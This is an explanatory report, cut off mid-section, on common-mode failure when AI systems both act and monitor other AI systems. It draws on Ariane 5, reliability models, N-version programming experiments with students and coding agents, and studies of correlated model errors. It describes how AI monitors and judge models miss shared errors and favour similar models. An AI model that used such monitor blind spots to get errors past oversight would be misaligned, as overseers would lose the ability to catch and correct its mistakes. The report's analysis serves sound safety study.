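# Common-mode failure when AI systems both drive change and monitor it

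## What is common-mode failure, and why might AI monitoring suffer from it?

A common-mode failure occurs when several parts of a system fail in the same way, usually from one cause, so that none of them can cover for another. Engineers know it mainly as a weakness of backups, because a spare protects a machine only against faults that the two do not share. The same weakness may now matter for artificial intelligence, as AI systems write software and speed up research, and companies increasingly use other AI systems to check the results. If the checking systems tend to repeat the mistakes of the systems they check, they will miss some of the errors they are meant to catch.

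### The Ariane 5 launch of 1996

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight and broke up after about 40 seconds. To steer, it relied on an inertial reference unit, a device with its own computer that works out the rocket's orientation and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The rocket carried two of these units, one active and one running alongside it on standby, and the main computer would switch to the standby if the active unit failed. According to the official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the two units had identical hardware and software. The standby failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

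The software failed when it tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, because the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number that format can hold. The units were almost the same as those on Ariane 4, whose early flight path never produced so large a value, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. When the conversion failed, each unit reported the error and shut down, as its specification required after any software fault. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart. The calculation that overflowed had no use after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it running for commonality with Ariane 4.

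Shutting down is a sensible response to a random hardware fault, because the other unit is unlikely to fail at the same moment. But it is a bad response to a design error that both units share. Here it switched off both units, though neither had anything physically wrong with it.

The tests failed for a related reason. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody used the trajectory to work out whether the value could overflow. The testers worked from the same specification and didn't test the units against the trajectory either, so the omission that let the fault through also kept these tests from finding it. Simulations of the complete flight did take place, but they used software stand-ins instead of the real units.

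### Terms

Redundancy means duplicating a critical part so that the system still works if one copy fails. Its value depends on the copies failing independently, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. Two copies that each fail rarely and independently will almost never fail together.

In a common-cause failure, several parts fail because of one shared cause, as when two power supplies plugged into the same socket both go dead. In a common-mode failure, several parts fail in the same way. The two usually occur together, but not always. A fire might cut one sensor's cable and make another sensor read too high. Those failures share a cause but not a mode, and anyone who compared the sensors would at least see that something was wrong. Comparing them would reveal nothing if both gave the same wrong answer. Ariane's units shared both the cause and the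 mode.

In this report, an acting system is an AI system whose decisions or outputs change the world and may need correcting. A monitor is any tool or person that forecasts, audits or watches the effects of an acting system, and its miss rate is the share of real errors that it fails to flag. A monitor's failures are harder to notice than a backup's. When both of Ariane's units stopped, the result was visible from the ground, but a monitor that misses an error raises no alarm, just as it would if there were no error.

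### AI in both roles

AI most plainly both drives change and monitors it in software. AI now generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026) reports a similar shift on GitHub, the largest platform for sharing code. More than 40% of the 110 million pull requests (proposed code changes) there in September 2026 began as drafts by AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The share in March was 17%.

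Some of this work goes into building the next AI systems, though how much it contributes is uncertain even within one company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found that AI had automated some components of AI research and development, but that humans remained involved and there was no significant end-to-end acceleration. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of Google DeepMind, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

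AI systems also do monitoring. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company uses for its internal agents. The first layer consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and humans respond only after those. Google Cloud has placed AI agents at every stage of its software development to catch security flaws, because it says human teams cannot work at the scale and speed of AI-driven attacks. AI code review is now common enough to have its own benchmark, *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026), which scores review agents on representative GitHub pull requests.

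### The hope

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for tools of this sort in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. The essay is about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss. They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of that risk today, but argue that AI could also help people see dangers coming, agree on a response and carry it out.

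Forecasting is the leading example. Good forecasts of new technologies and their strategic effects would give people time to prepare, and a forecasting system with a strong enough track record might lead rival parties to expect the same things. Fact-checking systems could help people know what is reliable and could also grade other AI systems for truthfulness. Treaty verification is perhaps the most striking case. States sometimes decline an agreement that all of them would like because none can be sure the others will keep it. An AI arms inspector could examine a sensitive site without leaking what it saw, which a human inspector cannot promise as credibly. Other examples are AI screening for dangerous pathogens and the automation of AI safety research.

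They argue that market demand will eventually produce many of these tools, so a deliberate push might speed them up by only months, or by a few years in less profitable areas. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before the danger it addresses. They therefore suggest that around 30% of the people who work on existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

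The essay warns that coordination tools might help a small clique take and hold power, and that commitment tools might lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them. But its main text does not consider that the protective systems might err in the same places as the systems that create the danger.

### The worry

That possibility can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. People come to depend on AI monitors.
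2. Monitors and acting systems share causes of error.
3. Monitors therefore miss more of the acting systems' errors than their average miss rate suggests.
4. The overlap is greatest in novel, high-stakes cases.
5. No independent check catches the remaining errors in time.

Pressure to depend on AI is already visible in software firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, using differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools to isolate the tools' effect. Coding became more productive, but output did not rise to match. Where firms used AI agents, the obstacle was code review: reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The study does not show that these firms gave up human review, but the added review work gives them an obvious reason to hand reviewing to AI too.

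Dependence can do harm because monitors may perform worse than their scores suggest. A miss rate is an average over a set of test errors, and the errors of a particular acting system may be very different. Suppose a code reviewer misses 10% of all bugs and learned what normal code looks like from the same material as the model whose code it reviews. Both may then treat the same unsafe habit as normal, so the reviewer could miss far more than 10% of that model's bugs, and the published figure would not show this.

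Ariane 5 shows why the overlap might be worst in unfamiliar conditions. The inertial unit had a good record on Ariane 4, where the flight path could not produce the dangerous value. Ariane 5's new trajectory exposed the fault in both units at once. AI forecasters and auditors likewise build their records mostly on ordinary cases, because those have known answers. If two systems depend on the same assumption, it may cause no trouble until it stops being true, which is when people most need a warning. The analogy makes this plausible but does not prove it. Two AI models are rarely as alike as two copies of one program, and how alike they are has to be measured.

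The argument depends on shared errors being concentrated in hard cases and on the lack of an independent check. If the errors were spread evenly over easy and hard cases, users could measure the loss of accuracy and allow for it. If there were an independent check, such as a physical measurement or a court case, the monitor's misses would eventually come to light, though they could do damage in the meantime. Ariane's engineers learned of their error within a minute of launch, when the rocket was destroyed. An error in a treaty inspection or a pandemic forecast might take years to surface, or might do its damage before anyone could act.

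### The opposing view

A defender of AI monitoring can accept that monitors share errors with acting systems and still want more monitors, because without them nobody would check much of what AI now produces. Suppose an acting system makes 1,000 errors a month that no person has time to search for, and a monitor with an advertised miss rate of 10% actually misses 40% of them because it shares the system's blind spots. The monitor still catches 600 errors a month that would otherwise go unnoticed.

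The history of Ariane 5 also supports this side. The reviews that missed the overflow had successfully handled "literally thousands of problems and potential failures", in Lions's words, and nobody concluded that the programme would have done better without the reviews. The paired units also protected the rocket against the random breakdown of one piece of hardware, as their designers intended. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, notes that the board's recommendations did not implicate the system's architecture. The agency planned to switch off the useless calculation after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down on a fault, and test the electronics with real trajectories.

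A shared flaw can sometimes still be detected. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software on a computer with the actual flight path as input, and the same failure occurred. Running the flawed program on the right data was enough to reveal the flaw. An AI monitor may have a similar advantage over the system it watches, even if the two are closely related, because it can run the finished code or look at results that did not exist when the acting system made its choice.

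Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AI tools had also found unknown flaws in software that people had already tested thoroughly. CodeMender, its agent for repairing security flaws, fixed one crash with a patch of a few lines. The crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements in a file. Human reviewers are hardly independent of one another. Partners at several contractual levels had jointly agreed to leave unprotected the conversion that caused Ariane's failure, and the reviews that followed involved all the major partners as well as outside experts.

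Much of the disagreement is about what a monitor replaces. In the example above, the 600 catches are all gain if nobody was checking before. But suppose human reviewers had been catching 700 of the 1,000 errors, and their employer dismissed them because it believed the advertised 10% miss rate and expected the monitor to catch 900. The employer would then catch 100 fewer errors each month than before, while believing it caught 200 more. At Google, human developers still review AI-written code, and at OpenAI, people still back up the automated layers, so at both companies AI has so far added to the human check without wholly replacing it.

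## How much protection is lost when checks are not independent?

Suppose a monitor with an advertised miss rate of 10% actually misses 40% of errors, as in the example above, and its owner adds a second monitor of the same kind. If the two miss errors independently, only 16% of errors will get past both (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). But if the first monitor misses so many because it shares blind spots with the acting system, the second may have the same blind spots, and 34% of errors could still get past both. The difference depends on the fraction of errors that every monitor is bound to miss.

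### The chance that an error passes every monitor

Let p be the acting system's error rate, meaning the chance that any one of its decisions is wrong. Some of these errors have a cause that the monitors share, so no monitor will catch them. Their share of all the acting system's errors is the shared-error fraction, b. Each monitor can catch the other errors, a fraction 1 − b, and misses them at a rate m. If k monitors miss these other errors independently, the chance that all k miss a given one is mᵏ. The chance that a decision is wrong and that no monitor notices is therefore

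p[b + (1 − b)mᵏ].

With b = 0 this becomes pmᵏ, which shrinks quickly as the owner adds monitors. With any larger b, it can never fall below pb. (The 34% above comes from setting b to one third, m to 0.1 and k to 2.)

In this example, an acting system is wrong once in 100 decisions (p = 0.01), each monitor misses 5% of the errors it could catch (m = 0.05), and the shared-error fraction is 10% (b = 0.1). With one monitor, the undetected error rate is 0.00145, compared with 0.0005 if the checks were independent. With three monitors, it is about 0.001, compared with 0.00000125. The table gives the same results per million decisions.

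| Monitors | Undetected errors if independent (b = 0) | Undetected errors if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 500 | 1,450 |
| 2 | 25 | 1,023 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1,001 |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 1,000 |

The first monitor is worth having, since it removes more than 85% of the errors. The third removes only about 21 more per million. The error from assuming independence grows from a factor of three with one monitor to a factor of 800 with three. Reducing b does much more than adding monitors. If b were 0.05, a single monitor would leave 975 undetected errors per million, fewer than any number of monitors could leave with b at 0.1.

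An accurate miss rate for one monitor is not enough to predict how several will perform together. Suppose the owner tests a monitor on a full sample of the acting system's own errors and correctly finds that it misses 14.5% of them. If the owner cubes that rate to predict how three monitors will perform, they will expect 30 undetected errors per million, when the true figure is 1,001.

Comparing the monitors with each other is even more misleading. Of the 10,000 errors in a million decisions, the first monitor flags 8,550. The second flags 95% of those, so it appears to miss only 5% of errors, and the first looks equally good when judged against the second. The owner would infer from these records that there were 9,000 errors in all and that about 23 escaped both monitors. The 1,000 shared errors appear in neither record, so someone has to find them another way.

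The formula also assumes that one alarm is enough to stop an error, but under that rule false alarms add up. If three monitors each wrongly and independently flag 5% of correct decisions, together they will flag about 14%. An owner who wanted fewer interruptions might act only when two of the three agree. In the example, that would leave 1,065 undetected errors per million, compared with 73 if the monitors missed errors independently. Changing the voting rule affects only the errors that the monitors can catch, not the shared ones.

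### The beta factor

Safety engineers use a similar calculation in the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is perhaps the most common way to account for common-cause failures across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's Norwegian University of Science and Technology lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The model splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a part from shared causes. The beta factor, β, is the shared part divided by λ.

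Consider two pressure sensors, either of which can shut down a plant. Some failures stay hidden until the next test, and the tests come at intervals of τ. The average chance that neither sensor works when the plant needs one is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

The first term covers independent failures and the second covers shared ones. If λτ is 0.02, a single sensor is out of action 1% of the time on average. With β at 0.1, the first term is about 0.0001 and the second is 0.001, so shared causes account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The second sensor makes the plant nine times safer, but it would make it 75 times safer if failures were independent. Using three sensors and requiring two to agree changes only the first term because, as Rausand and Lundteigen point out, a common cause in this model always disables every component. The formula for AI monitors has the same simplification,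 though real blind spots will often be partial.

The beta factor, β, describes duplicates that do the same job, whereas the shared-error fraction, b, describes an acting system and the monitors that check it. In both cases, adding components reduces only the independent part, so a small shared part soon outweighs it.

Engineers often estimate β from a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, has 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, training and environmental control. It gives β values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and final elements such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and the scores look arbitrary.

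Field records suggest higher values. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, derived beta factors from operating experience for the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF. Their results, which Lundteigen (2016) reproduces in seminar slides, range from 11% to 20% across seven types of equipment, including gas detectors, fire dampers and shutdown valves. The industry's 2013 handbook had given 5% to 7% for the same types. The 10% in the worked example is therefore realistic for hardware, but it isn't evidence about AI monitors, which don't share causes of failure such as corrosion or a common maintenance crew. The more useful lesson is that an industry with decades of practice assumed about half the dependence found in its own records, or less.

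### Hard cases

A shared fraction suggests a shared defect. But two systems can fail together without one, simply because some cases are harder than others.

Eckhardt and Lee, two NASA researchers, worked this out for N-version programming in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that competent teams might write, and defined an input's difficulty as the proportion of those programs that would fail on it.

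On an input with difficulty θ, two versions drawn at random both fail with probability θ². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, one averages θ² over all the inputs the system will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The first term is what independence would give. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

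For example, suppose 99% of cases are easy and 1% are hard, and each version fails on 0.1% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones. Each version then fails on 0.499% of cases overall. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on 25 cases per million. The variance adds 1,576, so the true figure is 1,601, or 64 times as many. About 80% of each version's failures fall on hard cases, so once one version has failed, the case is probably hard, and the chance that the other has failed too rises from 0.5% to 32%.

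The programs in this example failed together even though the teams worked independently and did not make the same mistake for the same reason. A low failure rate is not reassuring either, because how far the failures depart from independence depends on how unevenly they are spread.

Unlike a fixed shared-error fraction, the model does not necessarily put a floor under the joint failure rate. If each version has only a 40% chance of failing on a hard case, every further version eliminates about 60% of the remaining joint failures, compared with 99.5% if the versions were independent. Majority voting is more fragile. Eckhardt and Lee showed that if more than half of all versions fail on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. They also gave a mild example in which 99% of inputs cause no failures in any version and even the hardest inputs cause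 only 10% of versions to fail. Getting the system's failure rate below one in a billion would then take 17 versions, not the five that independence implies. They chose these figures for illustration, because nobody had yet measured how difficulty varies in real software.

### Two methods instead of one

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method, A and B, then has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance gives way to a covariance, which measures how far the cases that are hard for A are also hard for B:

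P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 1% of cases are also hard for method B, but a different 1%. With the same failure rates as before, joint failures drop from 1,601 per million to 9, fewer than the 25 that independence would give. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a later paper that builds on both models, describes a negative covariance as unlikely in practice, but also describes the Eckhardt and Lee result as the worst case. Two equally variable patterns can't have a covariance greater than their variance, so using a different method should at least do no harm if it is as good as the first.

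This version of the model suits AI monitoring well because doing a task and checking it are different activities. A's difficulty is the chance that the acting system gets a case wrong, and B's is the chance that the monitor would miss the error. When an AI system has to factor large numbers, some are much harder than others, but a monitor can easily check any answer by multiplying the factors together. The monitor's miss rate hardly varies, so the covariance is close to zero even though the acting system's errors cluster on hard cases. The covariance is likely to be higher when a monitor has to judge whether an economic forecast is sensible, since whatever made the future hard to predict will probably make the forecast hard to judge.

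### The experiment of 1986

In the mid-1980s, engineers were already using paired programs in the Airbus A310's wing controls and in Swedish railway signalling, but it was still an open question whether separately written programs fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program for a simple missile-defence system. The program had to examine radar points, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and had instructions not to discuss the project with each other.

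Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would give about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 Shape of Code blog post that revisits the data. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so the overlap wasn't a product of one university's teaching.

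Some of the faults were misunderstandings that several students shared. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by testing only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that this might be because testing tends to catch idiosyncratic mistakes and miss common ones.

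Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students criticized the result for years. They argued that the programs were classroom exercises, with too little testing and no prescribed development method, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of them identical. Knight and Leveson eventually answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

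Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that had published failure rates. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Nobody had tested the UCLA programs' failures for independence. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, which they thought left little room for the programs to differ.

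Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the statistical question. A NASA-led group that included one of their critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. The critics' doubts about how far Knight and Leveson's result generalises are better founded, because the programmers were mostly students, the programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and there was only one task. Knight and Leveson acknowledged these limits in 1986 and never claimed that redundancy was useless.

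Combining programs by majority vote helped a good deal. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) compared single programs from the 1986 data with groups of three. Single programs failed on 698 inputs per million on average, and groups of three on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about one. In the NASA data, the improvement ranged from 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on the operating conditions. It was smallest in the conditions where single programs were most reliable, which suggests that the errors left in good programs may be the ones they share. But this isn't a general rule, because when Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the 1986 data, the improvement tended to grow.

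The dispute mattered because some safety claims rest almost entirely on independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered three programs that each fail once in a million runs, with a vote every second. If the failures are independent, the chance of a system failure in any given hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. Testing can't settle the matter at such low failure rates, because a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Shared errors are easier to test for in AI monitors. In the first example, they make up a tenth of all errors, so a few dozen known errors would probably reveal them, provided that somebody found those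 errors without relying on the monitors.

Redundancy has worked better in practice than the theory might suggest. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of catastrophic failures from software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse programs, such as those on several Airbus aircraft. They called this weak evidence, since the programs might have done as well alone. They also describe a more surprising result from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The second copy let the system survive 82% of the failures that software caused. Many of these failures occurred only in particular states of the operating system and other programs, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at the same time. Redundancy did not protect Ariane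 5, because both of its paired units received the same fatal value.

### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models from several companies, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the rest never produced the required program.

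The 48 programs were then tested on a million random inputs, and 27 made no mistakes. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Using a different language or tool did not eliminate the overlap. Among pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of 158 such pairs from different tools.

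Ron and colleagues traced most of the failures to one piece of geometry. Two of the 15 conditions require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the agents' programs computed the circle that passes through all three points. But if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can cover them, so these programs rejected points that did fit. A smaller group of failures came from a rule about angles that programmers can implement in two ways, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but give different answers in very close cases.

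The paper's summary attributes most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the angle-rule error better than the circle error, which the detailed analysis treats as a plain implementation mistake. Clearer instructions can fix an ambiguity, but they will not stop a monitor with the same misconception about circles from approving the wrong answer.

Voting still reduced failures, but by far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and counted a group as failing when at least two of its members failed on the same input. The mean number of failures fell from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Under independence, a group of three would have failed about 0.3 times per million, because independence predicts 115 joint failures across the 1,128 pairs of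 the 48 programs, or about 0.1 per pair, and each group contains three pairs.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Mean failures per million, single program | 698 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, groups of three | 37 | 131 |
| Groups of three if failures were independent | About 1 | About 0.3 |
| Improvement from voting | 19-fold | 3-fold |

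Redundancy made the system more reliable in both experiments, but by much less than it would have if failures were independent. Voting helped the coding agents less than the students, even though the agents' joint failures were about four times the number expected under independence, compared with ten times for the students. This happened because a count of joint failures doesn't include how many programs failed each time. Among the students' programs in 1986, 71% of joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, so most groups of three could outvote the faulty ones.

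The agents' failures were far more concentrated. The published figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of all groups of three would then contain at least two of those 18 and fail on those inputs, giving a mean of roughly 131 failures, which is what Ron and colleagues found. Most groups would have no failures, as was true of 68% of them, and nearly all the others would fail 419 times. Much of the drop in the mean came from outvoting a single very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been 173 per million, not far above the 131 for groups of three. Outvoting it is still a benefit for anyone who can't tell in advance which program is the bad one.

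The experiment covers one task, with a single attempt for each combination of tool, model and language, so the exact figures could easily have been different. The specification was published in 1986, so some of the models may have been trained on it.

Majority voting is also a stricter test than a monitor has to pass, because a monitor only needs to raise an alarm. Any disagreement between the programs could serve as one, though someone would still have to work out which program was right. If 18 programs share the 419 failures, only about 5% of groups would consist entirely of those programs. If every disagreement raised an alarm, there would be at most about 20 silent failures per million on average, compared with 131 under majority voting. If the programs had failed independently, silent failures would have been rarer than one in a billion.

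## Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

The coding agents shared many of their failures, but they were all writing the same small program. Other researchers have compared hundreds of models on thousands of questions and also found that models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. How much more often depends on the task, the models and what the researchers count as a shared mistake.

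### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, made the largest comparison, using records from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Helm, run by Stanford, had the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The other, run by the AI company Hugging Face, had the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

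On Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random picks among them would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, the models agreed 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. Almost every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. These baselines are rather low, though, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to the truth than others, which would lead good models to choose the same ones.

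They then used a regression to find which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more, as did more accurate models, even after controlling for these other features. On Helm, the regression results imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of the questions both got wrong, compared with 60% for two average models. This might be because better models no longer make idiosyncratic mistakes but still make the common ones.

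Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often both are wrong. Two models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer every time they did.

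### A measure that allows for accuracy

Counting all agreement has the opposite problem, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that corrects for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%. They would pick the same wrong option on a third of that 9%, so they would agree on 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version uses the probability each model assigns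 to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues used the measure to study judge models, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of other AI systems. They asked 39 models to answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judges then decided, without an answer key, whether each answer was right. They measured similarity using the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

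All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Much of this was deserved, since the more similar models were often more accurate. But after controlling for accuracy, the correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model was still between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Excluding a judge's own answers from an evaluation therefore doesn't remove its bias. The experiment can't show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

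They also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. If this continues, the most capable monitors will tend to share the most errors with the most capable acting systems.

### The effective number of checks

One way to deal with an unreliable judge is to use a panel of judges. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges the panel is equivalent to.

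Record each judge's result on a case as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's results, and let r be the mean error correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how far two judges err on the same cases. The variance of the average of k judges is

(σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)r].

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checks:

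n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this calculation to nine judge models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs already had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the effective number of checks was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. More judges of the same kind could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

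The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. An owner wouldn't know in advance which judge was best, so a panel still offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been if the judges had erred independently. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas with independent errors they would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Every judge was wrong on 51 pairs, but independent errors would predict fewer than one such pair.

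Kohli reports that people do better, with an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 across the three datasets. To get these figures, Kohli drew ten labels at random for each pair from the recorded distribution of human answers, treating the people who gave them as interchangeable rather than following individuals through the test. The comparison favours people slightly because it uses ten labels against nine judges. It favours them more because the human majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct, and the models that avoid it count as wrong. The result is good evidence that models depart from the human majority together, but weaker evidence that people share fewer errors of fact.

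A panel can still be useful when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their effective number was only about 2.6, yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge.

The effective number of judges also doesn't determine how often they all fail at once, because it depends only on how judges err in pairs. If three judges are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated, the formula gives an effective number of three. But all three fail together on a quarter of cases if the number of wrong judges is always odd, and never if it is always even.

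For monitoring, the rate at which all models fail together is often the more important figure. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured it directly for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The best model was wrong on 16.4%, so about a third of its errors were on problems that every other model also got wrong. If the other 66 had monitored it by solving the same problems, the shared-error fraction would have been about 0.3.

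Multiple-choice tests can hide mistakes that all models share. On a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. With options to choose from, at least one model out of dozens is likely to guess correctly. Monitors of real systems seldom have a short list that contains the right answer.

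### A different kind of judge

Kohli's judges were all general-purpose language models, and a judge with a different design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which choose from a fixed list of answers and report their confidence but don't write text. The paper compared them with inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on about 5,000 judgments that people had also made, such as ratings of essays and chatbot replies.

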